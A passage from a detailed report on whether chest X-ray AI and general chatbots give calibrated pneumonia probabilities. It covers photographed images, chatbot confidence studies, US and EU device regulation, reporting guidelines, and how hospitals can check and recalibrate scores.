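A larger experiment from the same year found bigger losses. Twelve people, nine of them medical residents, used various phones and monitors to take 6,453 photographs of X-rays from Boston and Stanford. A DenseNet-121 was trained on digital X-rays from Boston. Its average AUROC over six findings fell from 0.86 on the original Boston images to 0.77 on photographs of them, and from 0.75 to 0.67 on the Stanford images. The photographers worked at different angles and in different light, which may partly explain why the losses were larger than in *CheXternal*, where one physician tried to hold the phone steady.

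The researchers then "recalibrated" the model by training a network on altered X-rays, which is different from recalibrating probabilities. They wrote software that adds eight kinds of disturbance to digital X-rays, including motion blur, overexposure and moiré, and adjusted its settings until the altered images resembled 175 real photographs. After training on these images, the average AUROC on photographs rose from 0.77 to 0.84 for Boston and from 0.67 to 0.75 for Stanford. The network had learned to read photographs better. Platt scaling and temperature scaling could not have produced these gains, because neither changes the ranking of patients.

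For consolidation, the new network recovered only about half of the loss. The researchers reported AUROC, sensitivity, specificity and similar measures, none of which shows whether a score of 0.30 on a photograph means a 30% risk. *CheXternal* doesn't report calibration either.

One physician photographed the same 202 X-rays ten times with different combinations of phone, monitor and lighting. The researchers used the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the answers never change, to measure how much the model's answers depended on the combination. The 95% confidence interval was 0.39 to 0.77 for the original network and 0.85 to 0.93 for the one trained on altered images. If one phone raises the logit by 1 and another lowers it by 1, a patient whose predicted probability should be 10% gets 23% with the first and 4% with the second. A developer who fits one correction to a mixture of phones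 can remove the average error but not the difference between phones. Developers therefore have to train the model on altered images before they do ordinary recalibration on real photographs.

Both experiments used photographs of screens. Clinics that still print their films, as in parts of Botswana, would need a separate test.

### What chatbots can read on an X-ray

General chatbots accept both original X-ray images and photographs of them. *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that more and more people are uploading their scans to chatbots. Unlike CheXNet, a chatbot has no output that its developers trained to represent pneumonia. It generates its whole answer as text, including any percentage.

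Studies of how well chatbots detect pneumonia lag well behind the chatbots now available. Gillette, Lu and Heston (2025), in *Large Language Models Perform at Chance Level*, asked four chatbots to sort children's X-rays into bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia and normal, and found that they did no better than guessing. The versions included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, according to UW Medicine's *AI fails to reliably detect pediatric pneumonia on X-ray*. The task was unusually hard because bacterial and viral pneumonia can look alike on an X-ray, so the result is weaker evidence of how well chatbots make the simpler choice between pneumonia and no pneumonia. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations in Chest X-Ray Interpretation by Vision-Capable Large Language Models*, tested 13 diagnoses, including pneumonia of a whole lobe, but their newest model was GPT-4o.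 Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, used the more recent GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, but tested them on an enlarged heart and two kinds of fluid build-up instead of pneumonia.

These results are a poor guide to current chatbots, which have quickly become better at reading medical images. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of difficult cases from across radiology. In September 2025 the best model diagnosed about 30% of them correctly, compared with 83% for radiologists. Two months later the same group reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Gemini 3.0 Pro diagnosed 51% correctly, compared with 45% for trainees.

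Models that score well on radiology examinations do not always rely on the images. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (2026) compared models' scores with and without the images. Gemini 3 Pro benefited from the images, the Claude models improved modestly, and GPT-5.1 showed no statistically significant gain. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) found a similar spread between models on questions about chest X-rays. In one test, Gemma-4-26B answered 68.3% correctly and Mistral-Small-4 answered 53.3%.

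Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, directly tested whether nine commercial models, including Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, use the image. They used 219 images with a visible lesion, including chest X-rays, colonoscopy pictures and brain scans. Software erased the lesion and filled the gap with plausible tissue. In a control version, it made an edit of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion alone, so that a model could not do well just by detecting an edit. The researchers then asked each model whether the lesion was present.

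The models answered correctly for 83% to 89% of the original images. After the lesion was erased, they still reported it in 41% to 62% of cases. None of them reported a lesion on a blank grey image, so their answers did not depend on the question alone. They probably combined what remained visible with what usually appears in such an image.

Some of these apparent errors may be correct, because an erasure can leave traces of the disease outside the filled area. Specialists therefore reviewed 36 of the edited images and accepted 20 as showing no lesion. The models still reported the lesion on 43% of those 20 (confidence interval 32% to 56%), which is stronger evidence of error, though from few images. Gurram and colleagues also excluded chest findings that spread across the lungs, so their results apply more directly to a small, local pneumonia than to a widespread one.

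### What chatbots state about their own confidence

Researchers generally get a probability from a chatbot either by reading the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words or by asking it to state its confidence. Ordinary users can usually only ask.

*Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) used the first method with three open models for chest X-rays. Each model was asked whether the patient had pneumonia, and its values for "Yes" and "No" as the next word were compared. The paper warns that the resulting score "is not automatically a calibrated probability", partly because the two words may have very little combined probability. If a model gives 0.06% to "Yes", 0.04% to "No" and the rest to other words, comparing only those two gives a score of 60% for pneumonia, even though the model would almost certainly have written another word. The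 paper therefore treats scores in such cases only as a ranking.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how confident open models were about a collapsed lung, using 432 X-rays with the condition and 432 without.

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 97.6% | 50.0% | 0.476 |
| MedGemma | 99.2% | 66.3% | 0.329 |
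| Lingshu | 84.1% | 76.7% | 0.074 |

Qwen's main fault is that it almost never recognises a collapsed lung, although its result looks like extreme overconfidence. In a second test, it detected none of the 432 collapsed lungs that radiologists had outlined. Its large ECE in the table comes partly from a test set in which half the patients were ill. If 2% of patients had a collapsed lung, a model that always answered "no" would be right 98% of the time, and an average confidence of 97.6% would look almost perfectly calibrated. A low ECE in ordinary patients would be no more reassuring, because a model can have one without distinguishing ill patients from healthy ones, like the prevalence-only model in the first section, whose ECE was zero.

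Stated confidence can be even less informative. *HalluCXR* (2026) compared models' stated confidence in their answers about chest X-rays with whether those answers contained hallucinations, meaning invented or false findings. Qwen2-VL reported 100% confidence in 89% of its responses, and 73.6% of those responses contained a hallucination. Its ECE was 0.725, compared with 0.113 for the newer Gemini 3 Flash. Recalibration could lower Qwen2-VL's 100% to a more accurate 26%, but nearly every answer would get the same 26%, whether right or wrong. *HalluCXR* concludes that self-reported confidence is not a reliable safety indicator.

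These figures also depend on what counts as a correct answer. An automatic check in the same benchmark flagged hallucinations in 20.8% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers to the type of question that drew the shortest replies, but in more than 95% of its answers to the other two types. Longer replies make more claims, and one false claim is enough to count against the whole reply. If a chatbot adds "I am 90% confident" to a full description of an X-ray, the user cannot tell whether the 90% refers to the pneumonia or to everything in the reply.

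Developers can train models to state their confidence more accurately. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a report-writing model to state its confidence in each report. In a test of how well the training generalised, the ECE was 0.034, compared with 0.310 for the model without this training, and report quality stayed about the same. Calibrating confidence in single sentences remained harder, although it is closer to what a user wants to know about pneumonia than confidence in the whole report.

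The second version of RadLE tests whether models leave cases to a human when they should. The Decoder reports that 16 models and a panel of radiologists diagnosed 200 cases, rated their confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A correct answer given with high confidence earned full points, an equally confident wrong answer lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, with accuracy close to the radiologists', so its lower total reflects confident mistakes. Several models would have scored much better if they had declined more cases.

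This scoring penalises reckless guessing but does not specifically reward calibration. If lower confidence levels win and lose proportionally fewer points, a model with a chance p of being right and c points at stake has an expected score of c × (2p − 1). Whenever p is above one half, this is highest at maximum confidence, so a model that is 55% sure should claim the same confidence as one that is 99% sure. The Brier score avoids this problem because it is strictly proper. A good RadLE score is therefore evidence that a model distinguishes answers that are probably right from those that are probably wrong, but that is not enough for a user to interpret "70% likely to be pneumonia".

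According to The Decoder, the researchers behind the test accuse executives and investors of overstating what these models can do, and say that claims of AI outperforming 99% of doctors rest mostly on anecdotes or simulations.

### When the user is a patient

A patient at home lacks several things that help a hospital interpret a score.

A hospital can count how many of its emergency patients have pneumonia, but nobody knows the prevalence among people who upload X-rays to a website. Some have a fever and have just come from an emergency department. Others have an old X-ray from a routine check, or a report that has already ruled out pneumonia. A tool cannot distinguish these users by the image alone, but the correct probability differs between them. For example, a tool calibrated on a test set in which half the patients have pneumonia might display 80%. If the user resembles the acute admissions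 with respiratory symptoms described earlier, of whom 48% had pneumonia, the correct figure is 79%. If the user resembles the emergency patients without such symptoms, of whom 7% had it, the correct figure is 23%.

False alarms are a particular problem when few users have the disease. The commercial models in Gurram and colleagues' experiment reported a lesion on 9% to 31% of images that had none. If a chatbot gave false alarms for pneumonia at those rates and detected 85% of real cases, and 2% of its users had pneumonia, only 5% to 16% of its positive answers would be right.

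The user also has no clinical examination, so nobody has listened to their chest or measured their oxygen level. *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic* (2026) lists reading X-rays without adequate clinical context among the things that complicate diagnosis. Users can describe their symptoms to a chatbot, unlike a browser classifier, but the description may mislead. Gurram and colleagues cite an experiment on published cases in which one model's accuracy fell steeply after researchers added a misleading patient history. A user who writes "I'm sure it's only a cold" may get an answer that depends more on that sentence than on the X-ray.

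In a hospital, a radiologist usually reads the X-ray too and can catch some of the software's mistakes, as happened with some of the lung cancer patients in LungIMPACT. A lay user may seek a second opinion by rewording the question to the chatbot. This helps only if the mistakes vary with the wording, and *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* found that Qwen missed every collapsed lung with all four wordings tested. Several identical answers could make the user more confident without adding evidence.

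Finally, users seldom discover errors in the percentages. A person who sees "30%" and is healthy learns almost nothing about the tool, because most people with that score would also be healthy if the true risk were 3% or 40%. Only someone who collects the diagnoses of many users can check the percentages. Chester makes this harder because it keeps the images and scores on the user's device. This protects patients' privacy, but the developers cannot find out what happened to the people who saw 50% unless those people tell them.

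## Regulation, reporting standards and local checks

As of late 2026, neither American nor European device law explicitly requires the maker of a chest X-ray product to show that its percentage scores are calibrated. Makers have to provide evidence of accuracy, usually that the software ranks images well, flags the right ones or helps the doctors who use it. A product can pass all these tests with scores far from the true risk, so a hospital that wants to read a score as a probability usually has to check the calibration itself.

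### Clearance in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis. Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals if it meets four criteria, the first of which is that it does not analyse medical images. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) therefore treats any program that interprets X-rays as a device. The same applies to software that analyses phone photographs or other images for a medical purpose, even if they were not taken for one. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, quoted in Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, expects the guidance to have little effect on ordinary radiology AI.

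Chest X-ray products usually reach the market through a 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Triage software alerts clinicians to suspected cases so that they read them sooner, while detection software marks suspicious areas on the image. The rule for detection software lists sensitivity, specificity and predictive value among its examples of suitable accuracy measures, but not calibration. According to the text Innolitics reproduces, the labelling must also describe situations in which the product may fail and summarise how results varied with factors such as the imaging equipment.

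The FDA's public 2025 clearance summary for ChestView US, detection software from the French company Gleamer, contains no calibration measure. It does report AUROCs for consolidation, the finding closest to pneumonia. The software had an AUROC of 0.952 for consolidation on 3,884 X-ray cases. In a second study, doctors read 240 cases with and without the software. Using it raised their AUROC for consolidation by 0.099 among emergency physicians and 0.059 among radiologists.

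ChestView draws a solid box around a finding if its score is above a high threshold and a dotted box if the score is between a low threshold and the high one. It does not display a percentage. The published sensitivity and specificity are enough to calculate what each box means, assuming they stay the same at other hospitals.

| Marking for consolidation | Share of patients with consolidation | Share of patients without it | Chance of consolidation at 2% prevalence | At 20% prevalence |
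|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid box | 61.0% | 1.5% | 45% | 91% |
| Dotted box | 24.3% | 3.9% | 11% | 61% |
| No box | 14.7% | 94.6% | 0.3% | 4% |

A dotted box could justify a second look in one hospital and treatment in another.

The FDA's 2025 clearance summary for Annalise Enterprise, Australian triage software, covers five findings, none of them pneumonia. It reports AUROCs between 0.972 and 0.989, and sensitivity and specificity at several thresholds, but again no calibration measure. For a collapsed lung, raising the threshold from 0.35 to 0.40 lowered sensitivity from 93.1% to 90.7% and the false-positive rate from 4.4% to 3.3%. So 2.4% of patients with a collapsed lung and 1.1% of those without scored between the two thresholds. If 2% of a hospital's patients had the condition, only about 4% of those scoring in this range would have it, compared with the 35–40% that the scores would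 imply if read as probabilities. The estimate is rough because few images fall in this range, and the difference matters only if someone displays the score as a probability.

Newer products go through the same process. In September 2026 the FDA cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which also covers consolidation and is one of the first such products built on a foundation model (Hall, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, 2026).

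Clearance letters include a reminder that labelling must be truthful and not misleading. A maker that calls an uncalibrated score "the probability of pneumonia" could arguably breach this rule, but the rule does not require anyone to test calibration.

### Changes after clearance

According to the FDA's 2026 clearance letter for Qure.ai's qXR-Detect, a maker must file a new submission for a major change in its software's intended use, or for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Changes are exempt if they follow a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes planned modifications and how it will test them. The FDA authorised such a plan for qXR-Detect along with the product.

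In principle, a plan could let a maker recalibrate its software for each hospital, if the plan specified the method, the minimum number of cases and the test that the new version had to pass. Most products have no plan. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised that quarter, and only 12 of their records mention one. An FDA record from July 2026 shows that CXRDetectAI, a chest X-ray triage product, was cleared without a plan.

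### Device law and the AI Act in Europe

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. It puts software that informs diagnostic decisions in at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes, so a notified body must certify it. Notified bodies are independent organisations that member states have authorised to assess devices. The regulation requires diagnostic devices to be accurate enough for their intended purpose and makers to state the limits of that accuracy, but it does not mention calibration. European hospitals also have less published information to inspect than American ones. Makers must publish a summary of clinical performance only for implants and devices in class III, the highest class, so buyers of most X-ray software have to ask the supplier what it measured.

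The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will add duties. Medical devices that need a notified body count as high-risk systems under the Act, and recent amendments did not change this (Taylor Wessing, *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026). The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They delay the high-risk duties for AI in products covered by EU safety law until 2 August 2028 (European Parliament summary). The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), which contain the duties on accuracy and human oversight.

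Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and their instructions to state the relevant accuracy metrics. A maker could probably satisfy this with AUROC, sensitivity and specificity. Article 14, on human oversight, is a better basis for demanding calibration. It requires makers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and override the system. A doctor can hardly interpret "60%" correctly without knowing how often patients with that score have pneumonia. This argument is untested because Article 14's requirements do not apply yet.

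The duties could also become narrower before 2028. The amendments let the European Commission limit the AI Act's requirements where device law already has similar ones, according to the CADE Project's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI.

### Browser tools, research notices and chatbots

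The clearances above cover prescription products for clinicians, so they would not cover a public website that used the same network. In the US, a site that gives patients a pneumonia score falls outside the exemption because it analyses an image and because its users are not health professionals. In the EU, devices offered online to people in member states must meet the same rules as devices sold there by other means.

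Many research tools carry a notice such as "research use only" or "not for medical use". In both legal systems, whether software counts as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. A notice is evidence of that intention, but it doesn't exempt the software. A site that publishes a network for researchers to study its failures has a good case that it is not offering a medical device. The case is much weaker if the same site invites patients to "check your X-ray for pneumonia" and puts the notice at the bottom of the page. A hospital that uses a research tool to treat patients can't rely on the notice either, because the notice excludes that use.

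General chatbots are harder to classify because their makers offer them for almost any task. Under its guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a diagnostic recommendation, if a professional reviews the result. It still oversees software that also analyses the image to produce the findings. This distinction applies to software with a medical purpose. A chatbot that answers a patient's question about an uploaded X-ray may or may not have such a purpose, depending largely on how its maker presents it. The EU has had separate rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2025, but they do not require makers to measure accuracy for any particular disease.

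### What reporting guidelines ask for

Journals often ask researchers to follow a reporting guideline, a checklist of what a paper should disclose. The most demanding on calibration is TRIPOD+AI, for models that estimate the probability of a disease or a future outcome. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, ask researchers to specify every performance measure and plot they used, and list calibration as an example alongside discrimination and clinical utility. They recommend judging calibration from a graph with a smooth curve. Researchers should also:

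- explain any method they used to correct for a rare outcome, and whether they recalibrated the model afterwards;
- report performance with confidence intervals, including for key patient groups;
- describe any recalibration during testing, and how the updated model performed;
- justify the number of patients.

The first of these points addresses the main fault in the pneumonia-only CheXNet, its uncorrected class weights.

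STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, in which a test result is usually positive or negative. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 items that are new or changed from the 2015 version. No item mentions calibration, but two help readers assess it. Under these items, researchers report whether the disease is as common in the test data as in the intended patients, and give a table of test results, or their distribution, against the reference diagnosis. If they give that table for several bands of scores, readers can draw a reliability diagram from it.

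CLAIM, the *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, gives general guidance on reporting performance metrics and their uncertainty, which leaves researchers free to report only AUROC. Its 2024 update is more helpful on labels, recommending the term "reference standard" instead of "ground truth" because the label may be uncertain.

A team that tests a pneumonia model can therefore follow STARD-AI or CLAIM fully and never examine calibration. If the software shows users a percentage, TRIPOD+AI is more suitable, whatever the team calls the product. Even TRIPOD+AI covers only what researchers report, and it explicitly does not prescribe how to develop or test a model. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2025) is firmer and recommends a calibration plot as essential.

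### A local check in six steps

A hospital can run the following check on any product that lets it export the scores.

1. **Collect consecutive cases.** The software scores every eligible chest X-ray for a fixed period, ideally before doctors can see the output. Once they can see it, their reports may drift towards the software's answers and make it look more accurate than it is. The sample should include poor images, and only one X-ray per patient, so that someone with a long stay in intensive care does not count 20 times.
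2. **Fix the reference standard.** The hospital writes down what counts as pneumonia before anyone looks at the results. Two doctors who cannot see the score could review each patient's symptoms, scans, laboratory results and next 30 days, with a third to settle disagreements. Discharge codes are cheaper, but the doctor who chose the code may have relied on the same X-ray.
3. **Plot calibration overall and by group.** The main result is a reliability diagram with confidence intervals. The hospital should also draw separate diagrams for age, sex, department and type of scanner, choosing these groups in advance.
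4. **Recalibrate if the error would change decisions.** With few cases of pneumonia, it is safer to fit only an intercept. With a hundred or more, Platt scaling becomes reasonable.
5. **Test on fresh cases.** The corrected scores need a second sample, preferably from a later period.
6. **Monitor.** The hospital repeats the comparison at intervals, and whenever the software, the scanners or the mix of patients changes.

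### How many X-rays the check needs

As with recalibration, precision depends mainly on the number of patients with pneumonia. The table assumes a hospital that takes 50 eligible X-rays a day.

| Prevalence | Expected cases in 1,000 X-rays | X-rays needed for 100 cases | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 12 | 8,333 | 167 |
| 5% | 50 | 2,000 | 40 |
| 10% | 100 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 34.2% | 342 | 292 | 6 |

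If a hospital finds 12 cases in 1,000 X-rays, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.6% to 2.1%. If the software's average prediction were 2%, the hospital could not tell whether it was about right or too high by two-thirds. Using a fresh test sample of the same size doubles the number of X-rays needed. Small sample size was also a weakness of the recalibration with 163 Bangladeshi labels.

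Checking one part of the scale takes more patients than checking the average. To measure the observed frequency near a prediction of 10% to within three percentage points, a hospital needs

n = 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.03² ≈ 384

patients with scores close to 10%. If one patient in 20 has such a score, that means about 7,700 X-rays.

Doctors can check calibration by reviewing only a sample of the X-rays. Suppose the software scores 10,000 X-rays and 500 are above a chosen cut-off. Doctors review all 500, plus a random 500 of the other 9,500, and find 75 pneumonias in the first group and 2 in the second. Each reviewed X-ray in the second group represents 19, so the estimated total is 75 + 2 × 19 = 113, a prevalence of 1.1%. Without this weighting, the estimate would be 77 out of 1,000, or 7.7%, and recalibration based on it would be badly wrong. Doctors review 90% fewer X-rays with this design,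 but the estimate for low scores is imprecise. With 2 cases in 500, the number of pneumonias below the cut-off could plausibly be from 5 to 137.

### Who may recalibrate a cleared product

A hospital is free to measure a product's calibration and tell its doctors, for example, that about 20% of its own patients with a displayed probability of 60% had pneumonia. Changing the displayed number is legally riskier. In the US, the maker must follow the rules on changes described above. In the EU, anyone who modifies a device already on the market in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the maker's legal obligations.

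A hospital might instead write a small program that converts the product's score into a local probability. Its regulatory status in the US is unclear. Under FDA guidance, results from a legally marketed device generally count as "medical information" if the user follows the labelling, so the program might not count as analysing an image. But the FDA also regulates software that gives a specific diagnostic output or supports urgent decisions, and a program that estimates the probability of pneumonia for an emergency patient could do both. It is safer to ask the maker to apply the correction, or to adjust a threshold that users can already set.

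### Monitoring with late and missing diagnoses

A hospital can monitor some warning signs, such as a change in the alert rate, without knowing patients' diagnoses. A hospital that takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year takes about 385 a week. If the software normally flags 10% of them, the weekly rate will vary by chance but stay between 7% and 13% in most weeks. If a new scanner doubled the alert rate, the change would be noticeable within days. However, the alert rate doesn't show whether the extra alerts are correct, and an influenza outbreak could cause the same increase.

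The hospital needs diagnoses to answer that question, and they arrive slowly. At a prevalence of 1.2%, the same hospital has about 20 pneumonia cases a month, and the count can vary by chance from 12 to 29. If the true number rose to 30 a month while the predictions still added up to 20, a single month of data would be weak evidence of a problem. Three months of data would be convincing, with 90 cases against an expected 60, because chance would rarely produce more than about 76. If the hospital also waits 30 days for each patient's diagnosis, it may discover the error four months after it began.

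Missing diagnoses are worse than late ones because they distort the result. Suppose the software flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of them have pneumonia. Another 27 cases are among the 900 unflagged patients, but the hospital records only 9 of these because the other 18 patients recover at home or go to another hospital. If the hospital counts every patient without a recorded diagnosis as healthy, the software's sensitivity appears to be 82% (40 of 49) when it is really 60% (40 of 67). Calibration is affected too. If the software correctly predicts an average risk of 3% for the unflagged patients, its predictions will look too high because the recorded rate is only 1%, and recalibrating to the records would make them too low. The hospital can avoid these errors by following up a random sample of unflagged patients, by telephone if necessary.

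### Drift from seasons, scanners and epidemics

Seasonal changes in prevalence can make a well-calibrated model miscalibrated. If the prevalence of pneumonia doubles from 5% to 10% in winter, patients with a prediction of 20% have a true risk of about 35% according to the prevalence formula. The hospital could update the intercept every month, but case counts always lag. A correction based on January's patients may reach the software in March, when the wave is over and the corrected predictions are too high.

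New scanners are a different problem because they change the images. A hospital that replaces its scanners could suddenly introduce a difference like the one Zech and colleagues found between two departments with different scanners. Their evidence is indirect because they compared departments at one time and did not track calibration over the years, but it is still a good reason to repeat the check after any change of equipment.

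COVID-19 changed how common pneumonia was, how it typically looked on an X-ray, which patients came to hospital and whom doctors chose to X-ray. Giving a model a new intercept after such an epidemic corrects only for the change in prevalence.

Apparent drift can also be due to chance, as was most of the gain that Shin and colleagues first found for collapsed lungs in the youngest children. A hospital that recalibrates after every bad month will therefore often make its scores worse.

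### Small hospitals

Small hospitals may be unable to carry out these local checks. A site with 10 chest X-rays a day and a prevalence of 1.2% needs more than two years to collect 100 pneumonia cases, and by then the supplier has probably changed the software. The site may also have no statistician and no doctors with time to review cases.

Hospitals could pool their X-rays in a shared registry to check calibration. Twenty sites that each contributed 500 X-rays would have about 120 pneumonia cases in total, enough to estimate a common calibration slope. A common intercept is harder to estimate because the intercept depends on each site's prevalence. A site with only 6 cases can estimate its odds of pneumonia only to within a factor of about 2.2 in either direction. Pooling therefore works best when each site also has a separate estimate of how common pneumonia is, for instance from several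 years of checked records.

Suppliers could monitor their own products by comparing scores across all their customers, and may notice that one scanner model produces unusually high scores. But they rarely learn the patients' final diagnoses, and they have a commercial reason not to look for problems. Existing duties only partly address this. American makers must report serious adverse events, but scores that are consistently too high may never cause an event that anyone traces to the software. From August 2028, the AI Act will require European hospitals to monitor high-risk systems according to the maker's instructions, which will help only if those instructions explain how to check the scores.

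A national body could test every product on the same hidden set of X-rays with carefully established diagnoses. Hospitals would not have to repeat the most expensive work, and the tests would expose gross errors such as uncorrected class weights. But a hospital could not learn from the results how often its own patients with a 30% score have pneumonia, and the test images would gradually become outdated.

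Even a small hospital can check its alerts. If the software flags a tenth of X-rays, 500 X-rays produce 50 alerts, which would take the site above about seven weeks to collect. If 10 of the 50 patients turn out to have pneumonia, the positive predictive value is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 34%. The hospital can then follow up 300 randomly chosen patients without an alert. If none has pneumonia, the true rate among such patients is probably below about 1%. A doctor can learn roughly what an alert means from these two figures, but they are not enough to justify displaying a percentage, which the hospital can turn off if the product allows it.
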